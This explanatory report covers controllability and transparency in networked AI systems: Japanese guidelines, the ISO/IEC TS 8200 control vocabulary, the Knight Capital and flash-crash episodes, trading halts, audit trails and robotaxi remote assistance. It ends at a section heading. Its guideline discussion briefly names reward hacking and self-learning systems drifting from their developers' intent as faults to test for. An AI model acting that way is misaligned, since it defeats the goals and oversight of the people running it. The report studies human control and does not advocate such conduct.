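# Controllability and transparency as governance principles for networked AI systems

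## What controllability and transparency ask of a networked AI system

An AI network system is a set of AI systems connected over a network to one another or to other kinds of systems. Examples include a fleet of driverless taxis with its dispatch centre, the software that picks posts for a social media feed, and a group of software agents that hand tasks to one another. Since 2016, governments and standards bodies have asked for such systems to be controllable and transparent. Controllability means that a person or other authorised outside party can intervene in how a system functions. Transparency means that information about what a system does, how it does it and with what effect is available to a specified audience, which may be the operator (the organisation that runs the system and can intervene in it), a regulator, a person the system affects, or the public.

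Controllability and transparency are harder to provide when AI systems are connected. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Detailed Explanation on Key Points Concerning AI Utilization Principles* (2019), written by an expert group under Japan's communications ministry, gives a household example. A manufacturer updates the AI software in one appliance, but the robot that runs the house and the other appliances receive no matching update, so their judgments conflict with those of the updated appliance. No device has broken in the ordinary sense, and each presumably has an off switch, but the householder may not be able to tell which one to switch off or whether doing so will make things worse.

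The same experts listed further risks that networking can cause or amplify. A fault in one system can spread through the whole network. Interactions can become so complicated that nobody can verify how a decision was made. Several AI systems can make the same judgment at once, which can stop competition in a market from working. A few systems can also acquire too much influence.

### From "ensuring" to "paying attention"

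Japan presented both principles to the other G7 countries in April 2016, when it hosted their information and communication ministers in Takamatsu. Its one-slide handout, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, lists eight principles, each with a one-line explanation: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. The line for controllability reads "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". The line for transparency is about ensuring that people can explain and verify the system's behaviour. Both lines are worded as absolutes, and neither specifies who should do the ensuring.

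The ministry had been preparing for over a year. Souichirou Kozuka, in *Draft Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Guidelines for International Discussions*, a 2018 article in the Journal of Japanese Law, traces the work to a study group of early 2015. Its twelve members included engineers, economists and some industry representatives, but no lawyers. Its successor had forty-seven members, including a few lawyers. A third body, the Conference toward AI Network Society, began work in October 2016. Its members included professors, executives from NTT Data, NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi and the Japanese arms of IBM and Microsoft, and a public policy manager from Google.

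In July 2017 that body published the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions*. The draft added a ninth principle, "collaboration", which concerns how well systems connect and work together. The controllability principle now read, "Developers should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems." This made developers responsible, where the slide had named no one, but they only had to pay attention to controllability rather than ensure it. The new wording also dropped "by humans" and replaced "the AI network system" with "AI systems".

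That last change probably matters most for a network. A developer can test and stop the system it built, but the 2017 text puts nobody in charge of the larger system formed when several developers' systems connect. The closest it comes is in the comments on collaboration, where the drafters hope that developers will coordinate their efforts to control risk and watch for unintended events when their systems connect with others.

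In their comments on the controllability principle, the drafters recommend that developers try to verify and validate a system before release. Verification generally confirms that the system is formally consistent, and validation confirms that it is sound in substance. The drafters name two faults to look for. One is reward hacking, in which a system formally achieves its assigned goal but misses what the developer meant. The other occurs when a system learns in use, changing its own outputs or programs after release, and starts to work in ways its developer did not intend. The drafters suggest running these experiments in a laboratory or a sandbox (a closed and secured test environment).

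For a system in use, the comments cover supervision, meaning monitoring and warnings, and countermeasures, meaning shutting the system down, cutting it off from networks, or repairing it. Unlike a system that has been shut down, one that has been cut off may keep running. Developers should consider whether these measures are effective when applied by humans "or other trustworthy AI systems", but only "to the extent possible in light of the characteristics of the technologies". A developer whose technique makes shutdown ineffective could therefore still claim to have followed the principle.

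The Conference toward AI Network Society set tighter limits on the transparency principle, which covers only systems that might affect the life, body, freedom, privacy or property of users or third parties. Developers of these systems should pay attention to whether people can verify the inputs and outputs and explain the system's judgments, within a reasonable scope. Under footnote 7, developers have no duty to disclose algorithms, source code or learning data, and readers must interpret the principle with regard for privacy and trade secrets.

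An investigator can examine a system only from outside, by comparing its inputs with its outputs and hearing a reason for the result. That may be enough to settle a complaint about one system with one owner. In a network, one system's input is often the output of another company's system, so an investigator would need matching records from each company. The 2017 draft does not provide for this.

The guidelines also exempt development in closed spaces such as laboratories and sandboxes, provided that security there is sufficient. The drafters cited respect for academic freedom and the size of the likely effect on society. The exemption is sensible as long as the space really is closed. A system under test that can reach an outside network is no longer exempt, even if its developer is unaware of the connection.

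### Soft law, and what Kozuka found missing

The drafters wanted the principles to be "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law", meaning shared guidance without legal force that governments, companies and users could discuss and revise. They explain in the preface that AI technologies were still being developed, so it would be wrong to treat the principles as a first step to regulation. They also state, in the fourth of the document's five basic philosophies, that developers should not carry excessive burdens and that no particular technique should be put at a disadvantage.

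Kozuka calls the result state-induced self-regulation, in which industry would govern itself on terms drawn up under a ministry's auspices. His criticism that the drafters gave no explicit reason for avoiding a binding instrument is too harsh, since the preface does give one, but his other objections are harder to answer.

The guidelines do not mention enforcement. Several principles call for safety, security or privacy "by design", but the drafters do not explain what should follow if a developer leaves the design feature out. They also take some care to avoid discussing liability. They often use the word "risk", but they do not mention the legal consequences of neglecting, for example, the advance tests under the controllability principle. Kozuka remarks that a lawyer might well see such neglect as grounds for liability. In his reading, the drafters did not want to prejudge the matter.

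Kozuka's third objection is to the weight the guidelines put on explanation. He argues that accountability means answering for results, which a provider may have to do, depending on the circumstances, whether or not it has explained how the system works. Under the guidelines, the transparency principle is that judgments should be explainable, and the accountability principle is that users should be given information. He rejects the conclusion a developer could draw from this, that it only has to explain the mechanism to users, who then bear the risk of whatever the system does. The difference between explaining a system and answering for its results matters in networks, where each participant can accurately explain its own component while nobody answers for the harm.

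Industry could have written its own guidelines, but Kozuka suggests that the government's may serve developers as a "safe harbour". Compliance might not exempt developers from liability, but it could help show that they had acted in good faith. He infers this purpose from the fact that all nine principles address developers. His reading is plausible, though the preface explains the guidelines in terms of public trust and shared practice.

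Kozuka also reads the transparency principle more strictly than its wording requires. He takes it to mean that the developer of a self-learning system must make it possible to check afterwards how the system's learning led it to cause harm. Such a duty would be valuable, but the text, with its "reasonable scope" and "pay attention", does not impose it. The European Union, by contrast, has since made logging, human oversight and disclosure legal duties for some AI systems.

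### The successors, and the arrival of agents

In 2019, two years after the draft for developers, the Conference toward AI Network Society addressed companies that provide and use AI services in an explanation that is the most practical of the Japanese texts. If an AI system causes harm through machinery, the company's initial actions should include rolling the system back to an earlier saved state or switching to an alternative, shutting it down by kill switch, disconnecting it from the network, confirming what harm has occurred, and reporting to those concerned. A kill switch is a means of quickly stopping a system, or its access to others, on command. The explanation qualifies the kill switch and disconnection with "if possible", but not rolling back or switching to an alternative.

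When a human makes the final decision on an AI system's recommendation, that person may simply agree every time, so the company should decide in advance which points the person is to judge. When control passes from machine to human under certain conditions, the company should make clear who is responsible before, during and after the change, explain the conditions to users beforehand, and train them.

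The principle against forced disclosure of algorithms, source code and learning data reappears unchanged in 2019. The drafters added an expectation that companies log inputs and outputs for purposes such as finding the causes of accidents.

By 2026, networked AI systems were increasingly AI agents, which are AI models joined to software that lets them take actions, such as calling tools, over many steps. The software gives the model a goal and a list of available tools, perhaps a web browser, a mail account or a payment service. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or something stops it. An agent can also start and instruct other agents, called sub-agents. An ordinary chatbot's error stays on the screen until a person acts on it, but an agent may have already sent an email, deleted something or made a purchase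 by mistake.

Japan's current guidance, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), addressed AI agents in the version issued on 31 March 2026. The document, which merged three earlier sets of guidelines, defines an AI agent as an AI system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal", and a footnote adds that a certain degree of autonomy is enough. "Agentic AI" is the wider term for a goal-driven system that makes decisions and takes actions through multiple agents, which is nearly the same as an AI network system. Controllability is no longer a separate principle but an item under safety, which says that businesses should ensure that humans can control AI "as necessary", with periodic and objective monitoring, in proportion to the severity and likelihood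 of the harm. This wording restores the reference to humans and the verb "ensure", but the item applies to all AI and has no special provision for agents. The ministries leave practical methods to an appendix.

At the drafting committee's last meeting, on 5 March, one member complained that the security clause went no further than "reasonable measures" in light of current technology, according to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's summary, published in Japanese as *第九回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2026). Since AI can go on executing tasks with no human involved, the member suggested naming specific measures such as sandboxing. Another comment called for a basic view on how to divide responsibility between AI agents and humans. The security clause in the main text, published on 31 March, still refers to reasonable measures at the technological level of the time.

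The two ministries have slightly changed their position on transparency. Providing information "doesn't necessarily assume disclosure of algorithms or source code", and trade secrets still deserve respect, but a business that relies on this must also meet the separate demands for explanation and accountability. Accountability now means taking actual and legal responsibility for AI, and a footnote distinguishes it from explainability. The definitions therefore now include Kozuka's point about answering for results. The guidelines remain soft law and still lack enforcement. The ministries justify this by saying that legislation lags behind the technology and that detailed rules might inhibit innovation.

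### What a controller needs from the system

The Japanese texts assume that readers know what it means for humans to "control" an AI system. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, also known as TS 8200, gives a more exact account. "Control", in its engineering sense, means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output, and correcting the system when the two differ. Under TS 8200, the controller is an authorised human or another external agent, not the AI system itself. The specification leaves open which of the two should be in charge.

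They set two conditions for controllability:

- The system can represent its states to a controller, through internal parameters or observable characteristics, in such a way that the controller can control it.
- The system can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these cause it to pass from one state to another.

A state here is a stage of operation, such as idle, running or failed. The specification provides terms for what happens between controller and system, which the example of the household with the updated appliance can illustrate.

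| Term | Meaning in ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Example in a networked household |
|---|---|---|
| Control point | A part of the system's interface where a controller can apply controls: a function, a physical switch or a subsystem that receives signals | The oven's off switch, or the command channel in the owner's phone app |
| Span of control | The subset of control points that serve a specific purpose | Every switch and setting that can lower the heating |
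| Transfer of control | A change of controller, through a handover of control points; it does not itself apply any control | The robot releases the heating settings and the owner takes them over |
| Cost of control | The resources that control uses up, such as time and energy, together with its effects on the surroundings | Cutting the mains ends the conflict and thaws the freezer |
| Safe state | A state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control | The oven is off and cooling |
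| Out-of-control state | An unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions | The oven has lost its connection and keeps heating |

The condition that a system show its states makes transparency to the operator part of control. Suppose the oven sends the message "operating" both when it follows the robot's plan and when it has begun to override that plan. Any rule the owner adopts can depend only on the message, so the owner will give the same instruction in both situations, and it will be wrong in one of them. Adding switches would not help, because the owner lacks observability, the ability to tell from available signals what state the system is in.

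Poor observability weakens control even when the off switch works perfectly. An owner in doubt can always switch the oven off, and ISO/IEC favour this by classing uncertain states as unsafe. But needless stops are disruptive, and an operator who has been through several will be slower to stop the system again.

Observability requires less than explanation does. The owner needs to know that the oven is overriding the plan, but can act on this without knowing why. The specification notes that controllability can be important for systems whose techniques do not allow full explainability. It also describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. This seems right, because a person whom the law or an employer appoints to oversee a system can do little if the system provides no useful information and does not respond to commands.

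ISO/IEC recommend that designers define states that are meaningful for the system's business purpose, last long enough to test, and are visible to qualified people through logs, debugging tools, or similar means. A defined set of operations should also bring the system into each state. These requests are reasonable for one machine, but ten appliances with five states each have 5<sup>10</sup>, or 9,765,625, joint states, and nobody will test them all. The operator of a network has to decide which few combinations matter and build signals for those. If each appliance reports only on itself, all ten can report normal operation while they work against each other.

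Networks also complicate the condition about accepting instructions. The specification lists communication interruption as a cause of an out-of-control state, yet the Japanese texts of 2017 and 2019 list cutting a system off from the network as a countermeasure. If the operator's commands travel over the same connection, cutting it protects the other systems, but the operator can no longer send commands to the isolated one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the system does when it loses contact, and there is little concern if it moves to a safe state by itself.

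The Conference toward AI Network Society reproduced a design of this kind for a care robot. One block of the control unit contains the AI and handles only basic control. A separate block contains only the emergency stop, which can respond to a touch sensor, so the stop does not depend on the AI block. This is a good design for a robot that can drop a patient, but it is harder to apply to software agents, whose earlier actions may have effects on other companies' machines that no local stop will reverse.

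According to ISO/IEC, a transfer of control should ideally take place within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and interrupt the system as little as possible. During the transfer, the person may not know what the machine was about to do, and the machine may have no signal that the person has taken over. The engagement of control, the step in which a controller takes over a set of control points, can therefore include a confirmation.

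### Transparent to whom

Operators need signals quickly, while the system is running, but other audiences have different questions. The two ministries observe that countries differ in how they define transparency and in who must disclose what, and for what purpose. They cite the American standards institute NIST, which distinguishes between what happened in a system, how it reached a decision, and why it did so, which includes what the decision means to the user. An oven's status light shows only what is happening.

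A regulator usually gets involved after an incident. The Conference toward AI Network Society proposed that, after severe damage, a third-party body should investigate the cause and make recommendations. Any such body, or a public regulator in its place, needs an audit trail, which is a time-stamped record from which it can reconstruct a sequence of actions and who caused them. For this purpose, it matters much more that the record is complete and that the company can't alter it afterwards than that it is fast.

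People affected by an AI system have a narrower question, about their own case. The 2019 explanation gives the example of an employee whose employer uses AI in a personnel evaluation, and who can expect an explanation of the result. A reason specific to the case helps the employee, in terms they can check and dispute. The complete log would be useless to them and might expose colleagues' data.

The public needs to know which systems are in use, what they can do and how their makers manage the risks. One existing channel is the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 to work out common rules for generative AI. Organisations can report on how they follow its code of conduct, and the OECD publishes the reports. According to the two ministries, 25 organisations had reported by March 2026, including nine Japanese companies. The reports are the organisations' own accounts, which limits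 their value as evidence, but outsiders can use them to compare companies' promises.

Footnote 7 of the 2017 draft seems too broad because it waives disclosure of source code without distinguishing between publication and disclosure to a regulator. A company has fair grounds to refuse publication, which would reveal its secrets to competitors. But a regulator with a duty of confidentiality can inspect the code and keep it secret.

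In her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, or reasons why people cannot see into a system. The first is deliberate secrecy, when a company or state hides its methods. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people cannot read code even when it is open. The third is the scale and complexity of machine learning. A model may combine a very large number of learned values in ways that do not correspond to steps of human reasoning, so even a specialist with full access cannot give a simple account of one result.

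Secrecy, lack of literacy and complexity each require a different remedy. The law can address secrecy by ordering public disclosure or confidential access for an inspector. Lack of literacy requires intermediaries, such as auditors, journalists and expert witnesses, and explanations suited to the reader. The two ministries therefore want information to match each stakeholder's knowledge and ability. Neither remedy helps much with complexity. An order to publish a model's learned values would meet a demand for openness, but almost no one would understand the model any better.

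The distinction also gives a way to test a company's excuse for refusing to explain a decision. The company may say the system is too complex when it actually prefers to keep its method private, or it may claim a trade secret over a process that its own engineers do not understand. An inspector with confidential access can find out whether the real obstacle is secrecy or complexity.

Obstacles to transparency accumulate in a network of AI systems. Each company may withhold information about its part, and few people have the training to understand more than one part. Even if every part is open, the interactions between them can be impossible to analyze, as the Conference toward AI Network Society warned in its list of networking risks. Source code is of limited help because it describes what each system could do but doesn't record what the systems actually sent one another. Records of those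 exchanges are more useful to operators and investigators, but they exist only if someone arranged beforehand to keep them.

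## Automated share trading: order limits, trading halts and audit trails

An order to buy shares in the United States may pass through several companies' programs before it is filled. A broker's router splits the order and sends the parts to different exchanges, where they meet orders from rival firms' programs. Most of these programs follow fixed rules, and few are AI in today's sense. But nobody owns the network they form, and an error in it can cost hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour. Exchanges and regulators therefore have long experience of stopping automated systems they don't own and working out afterwards what those systems did.

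### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas, a broker in New Jersey, accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares in 2011 and 2012. On 1 August 2012 its order router traded millions of shares that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost over $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

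The router took a customer's order, the "parent", and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a parent order had been filled, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers so customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the installation.

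Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening at 9:30, orders carrying the reused flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. The router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and a short position of $3.15 billion in 74 others.

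ISO/IEC's definition of controllability requires a system to show its state and carry out instructions, and these two conditions help to locate the failure. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen showed positions without their limits, raised no automatic alarm, and fell behind when volume was high. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it did not send this information to the router.

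The router responded to the technicians' commands, but the technicians misjudged what the result would be. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well. Japan's 2019 guidance recommends rolling back to an earlier version as one of the first steps after an accident, but here the rollback spread the fault because the earlier version contained it.

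Observability failed first, but Knight could have limited the loss without a diagnosis. It only needed to notice that the router was sending far more orders than customers' orders could justify, and disconnect it from the market. Instead, Knight stayed connected while its technicians searched for the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no control comparing the router's orders with customers' orders, no procedure for halting the router, and no guidance for technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system.

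Knight had complied on paper, since its staff reviewed its controls in 2011, but they only listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October another Knight system traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight fixed only that system. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it lost when the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

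### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's losses came from one firm's defective code, but in the flash crash two years earlier, most of the programs seem to have worked as their owners intended. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited version of the report's summary.

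The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It finished in twenty minutes, although the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

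High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so once they had about 3,300 they began to sell too. Their trades raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Other firms bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares, which pushed share prices down too.

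By 2:45 p.m. the high-frequency traders were mostly trading contracts among themselves. In fourteen seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under its nine per cent rule, the fund's program could sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to those trades, roughly twelve times as many as the traders had absorbed. The program relied on trading volume, which did not show whether anyone wanted to buy.

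At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The pause guards against a cascade of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. These sales can push the price down to the level that triggers the next stop order. Duffy (2010), the head of the exchange's parent company, told the Senate that month that a fall of 12.75 points in about half a second had triggered the pause. More than 250 firms and 9,000 user IDs had been active in the market around that time, but the exchange did not have to contact any of them because it could stop matching orders.

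When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. The pause had given buyers time to return, but it had not stopped or corrected the fund's program, which kept selling until about 2:51 p.m. as prices recovered.

Pauses inside individual firms had a much worse effect. When prices moved too far, the systems of many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares stopped, as designed, so that staff could check for bad data or excessive risk. Some firms then resumed trading at worse prices or in smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew. Sell orders from the public reached exchanges with few buyers left, and some were matched with placeholder quotes, which dealers post far from the market price because they must always quote something. Shares traded at one cent and at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities because the prices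 differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

Each firm had a good reason to stop trading. But when one firm stops alone, the others keep trading without it, whereas a halt at the exchange stops buyers and sellers together. The same could be true of other networks whose participants depend on one another's services.

### Limits on orders, prices and whole markets

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires a broker's software to reject an order before it reaches the market if its price or size is out of range, if it looks like a duplicate, or if it would take the customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. Suppose a firm's limit is $100 million, it holds shares worth $70 million, and it has orders worth $20 million waiting at exchanges. A new order for $15 million would bring the total to $105 million, so the software rejects it. A check that counted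 only completed trades would put the total at $85 million and let the order through.

Knight's limits ignored waiting orders in this way. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on its account for unmatched trades, but had not connected the limit to any system that could block an order. The rule, which requires the chief executive to certify compliance annually, had by then been in force for a year. Knight certified only that it had "processes" to comply, which the SEC noted is not the same as certifying that the controls are adequate.

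Since 2018, the European Union's technical standard RTS 6 has also required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which must let them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every venue they are connected to. Firms must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is behind each order. This kind of kill function cannot reverse a completed trade, and a faulty program that is still running will replace the cancelled orders, so Knight would have needed to block new orders as well.

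Some asset managers believed these rules did not apply to them because a person approved each batch of orders with a click. The EU's markets supervisor, ESMA, rejected this view in a briefing of 26 February 2026, according to DAS INVESTMENT's *Algo-Trading*. If software sets even one parameter of an order, such as its time, price or volume, the trading can count as algorithmic even if a person approves it. This seems right, because a click that releases a long list of orders is weak evidence that anybody has examined them.

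The next set of limits applies to a single share, across all exchanges. Weeks after the flash crash, the SEC introduced a trial circuit breaker that automatically paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price changed by 10% within five minutes. Price bands later replaced it. They block trades at absurd prices, whereas the breaker could act only after the price had moved. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the bands' width as 5% for large shares and some funds and 10% for the rest, doubled around the opening and close. If a large share has averaged $40 over the past five minutes, it can trade only between $38 and $42. Trading pauses if the market for the share stays at the edge of the band.

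Market-wide halts, the last safeguard, did not take effect on 6 May 2010 because the Dow Jones index fell by less than the 10% then required. Under the rules in force since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for fifteen minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another fifteen, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

### Do halts calm markets?

The five-second pause is the best-known evidence that trading halts work, but it is one event, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without it. Critics worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt sell early to avoid being locked in, and their selling triggers the halt. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing modelled this in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) and found that a breaker can lower prices and raise volatility as the market nears the threshold.

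China's experience in January 2016 seems to fit the model. Its new rule paused the market for fifteen minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, the second time within minutes of reopening after the fifteen-minute pause, and the regulator withdrew the rule. Shares were already falling for other reasons, but the narrow gap between the two thresholds probably made investors hurry to sell before the market closed.

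American stock markets halted trading four times in March 2020, but the fall in prices never reached the 13% threshold. A working group of the exchanges concluded a year later that the halts had calmed trading and done no harm. The exchanges were judging their own rule, and central banks and governments were also intervening that month.

Halts in single shares can cause trouble when other prices depend on those shares. On 24 August 2015, many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, traded far from the value of their contents. An entry on Encyclopedia.pub describes the post-2010 rules as inadequate that day. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. A dealer cannot easily price a fund while some of the shares it holds are halted, so one halt can make the next more likely. These episodes suggest that halts should be brief, cover everything that trades together,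 and leave a wide gap before the next threshold.

Supervisors are asking whether existing trading halts will suit AI agents. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in mid-2026 that agents that respond alike to the same prompt could amplify volatility, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. She said firms were using autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly and a person could not realistically approve every action. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which agent features lead to herding. It is also considering whether markets need new circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. Legislators have drafted emergency shutdown bills for AI in general, but markets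 have a control point that many other networks lack, because an exchange can refuse every order that reaches it.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC and the CFTC released a preliminary report twelve days after the flash crash, according to *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010). Establishing the cause took much longer. By early July the CFTC's staff had analysed the complete E-Mini order book second by second, which was easier because the contract trades on one exchange. The SEC's staff needed nearly five months to do the same for shares, and their reconstruction covered only about 90% of the day's orders and trades.

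The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the release that accompanied its new Rule 613, explains the delay. Staff tried to combine the records of several exchanges and of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, but could not remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources into the right sequence. They eventually reconstructed the events from four exchanges' data, which contained more than 5.3 billion records. Even in normal times, if one broker reported sending an order and the other never reported receiving it, neither corrected the mismatch in FINRA's system.

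Rule 613 required the exchanges and FINRA to build a single audit trail for shares and listed options. It works in four steps:

1. The broker that receives an order records the customer's identifier, the terms and the time, using a synchronised clock.
2. Every firm that routes, changes, cancels or executes the order records that event.
3. All of them report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day.
4. A central repository links the events into one history of the order, which regulators can search.

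The SEC first proposed real-time reporting to the consolidated audit trail but dropped the idea after objections. Its initial estimate for building the system, which assumed real-time reporting, was about $4 billion. Delayed reporting is reasonable for investigators, but it means that no one can use the trail to stop a failure like Knight Capital's while it is happening. The trail also excludes futures, so it would not have recorded the E-Mini orders over which American prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao in 2015. He had allegedly placed them just before the 2010 flash crash, planning to cancel them.

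Concerns about cost and privacy have weakened support for the audit trail. The SEC estimated in 2016 that it would cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the actual figure was over $248 million by 2025, according to Mondaq's *The CAT’s Ninth Life*. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the order that set out who pays. Industry groups had also challenged the tracking of investors as unconstitutional, and a Texas judge paused that case the same month, according to Katten's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue*.

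The SEC has responded by scaling back the audit trail. Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025) reports that the repository no longer has to produce provisional links on the evening after a trade. Final links come on the fifth trading day, unless regulators ask for them sooner, and the repository may delete data after five years instead of six. In April 2026 the SEC (2026) opened a wider review that covered civil liberties and cybersecurity as well as cost.

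On 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 613 and run the audit trail itself with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same information as before. The trail no longer includes personal details, after earlier changes that the SEC has made permanent. The proposal would also end joint control by 29 exchanges and self-regulators, which the SEC found hard to administer, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. A single owner should make the trail easier to run. But in 2012 the SEC counted missing customer identities among the worst faults of the old records, and an investigator who needs a name will now presumably have to ask the broker again.

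Regulators also need a way to read so many records. According to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority receives a billion rows of market data a day and plans to use an AI agent to supervise about 9,000 smaller firms that report transactions.

### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

An audit trail records what trading programs did, but not the rules they followed. In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, which would have required risk controls for automated futures trading. Firms would also have had to keep every version of their trading code and show it to the CFTC or the Department of Justice on request, without a subpoena.

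Trading firms objected strongly, arguing that their code contained their strategies and that a leak from a government computer could destroy the value of years of work. They also wanted to keep the requirement for a subpoena, which a firm can contest in court. Supporters, including the CFTC's chairman, Timothy Massad, replied that firms would store the code themselves, that the agency did not intend to collect it routinely, and that it already protected other confidential records. If firms had no duty to preserve code, investigators might find that the version behind a disruption no longer existed.

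The CFTC softened its proposal in November 2016. Under the revised text, its staff would have needed either a subpoena or a "special call" approved by the commissioners to obtain code. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who had voted to publish the first version, dissented because the special call still bypassed the subpoena process. He became chairman the next year. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposed Regulation AT and adopted general principles instead, which leave exchanges to write rules against disruptive trading and give the agency no new access to code.

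The firms had a stronger case against giving regulators easy access to their code than against having to preserve it. The SEC used its existing powers to establish what Knight's programmers had done to Power Peg in 2003 and 2005, and the flash crash investigators learned of the 9% rule without a standing right to inspect code. Both inquiries, however, depended on firms still having the relevant records or being able to explain their programs. Requiring firms to keep each version of their code, and to hand it over under subpoena, would have met most of the investigators' needs with little risk to trade secrets, but the CFTC dropped the preservation requirement as well as the easier access.

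## Robotaxi fleets: remote assistance and reporting to regulators

A robotaxi, which is a taxi that drives itself with nobody at the wheel, can strand its passenger or block an ambulance if it stops on the road. Robotaxis are easy to stop but harder to get moving again. In 2023 activists immobilised them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. A fleet operator may have to get hundreds of stopped cars moving at once.

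### How a car gets help

Software in the car does the ordinary driving, using sensors and detailed maps. When it meets something it cannot resolve with enough confidence, such as a blocked lane, the process usually goes like this:

1. The car slows or stops and sends a request, with images from its cameras, to the operator's control centre.
2. A remote assistant looks at the scene and answers a question, for example whether a lane is closed, or suggests a way round.
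3. The software checks the answer against its sensor data and drives on.
4. If no answer arrives or the connection fails, the car waits or brings itself to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash.

California's rules distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers. An assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal, and can tell it to stop safely. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time. In ISO/IEC's terms, only remote driving involves a transfer of control, because the car's software still controls the steering and brakes when an assistant gives advice.

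This difference largely determines how many people a fleet needs. A remote driver can handle only one car at a time and needs a video link with almost no delay, since a car at 30 miles per hour covers about 13 metres a second. An assistant can look after many cars, because each needs help only briefly and a delay of a few seconds usually does no harm. Paying one remote driver per car would save a company little over an ordinary taxi firm, so companies have a strong reason to prefer advice. But the saving depends on few cars needing help at once.

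The minimal risk condition is the road equivalent of a safe state, but how safe it is depends on where the car stops. The *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, which contains the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules for commercial robotaxis, requires a manufacturer to explain how a failing car would move out of traffic "to the extent practicable". A car cannot do this if its driving software switches off. In October 2021, a diagnostic check in a Pony.ai test car apparently treated a tiny rounding difference as an error in the car's location and shut down the driving system. The car hit a road sign within 2.5 seconds.

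### The San Francisco power cut

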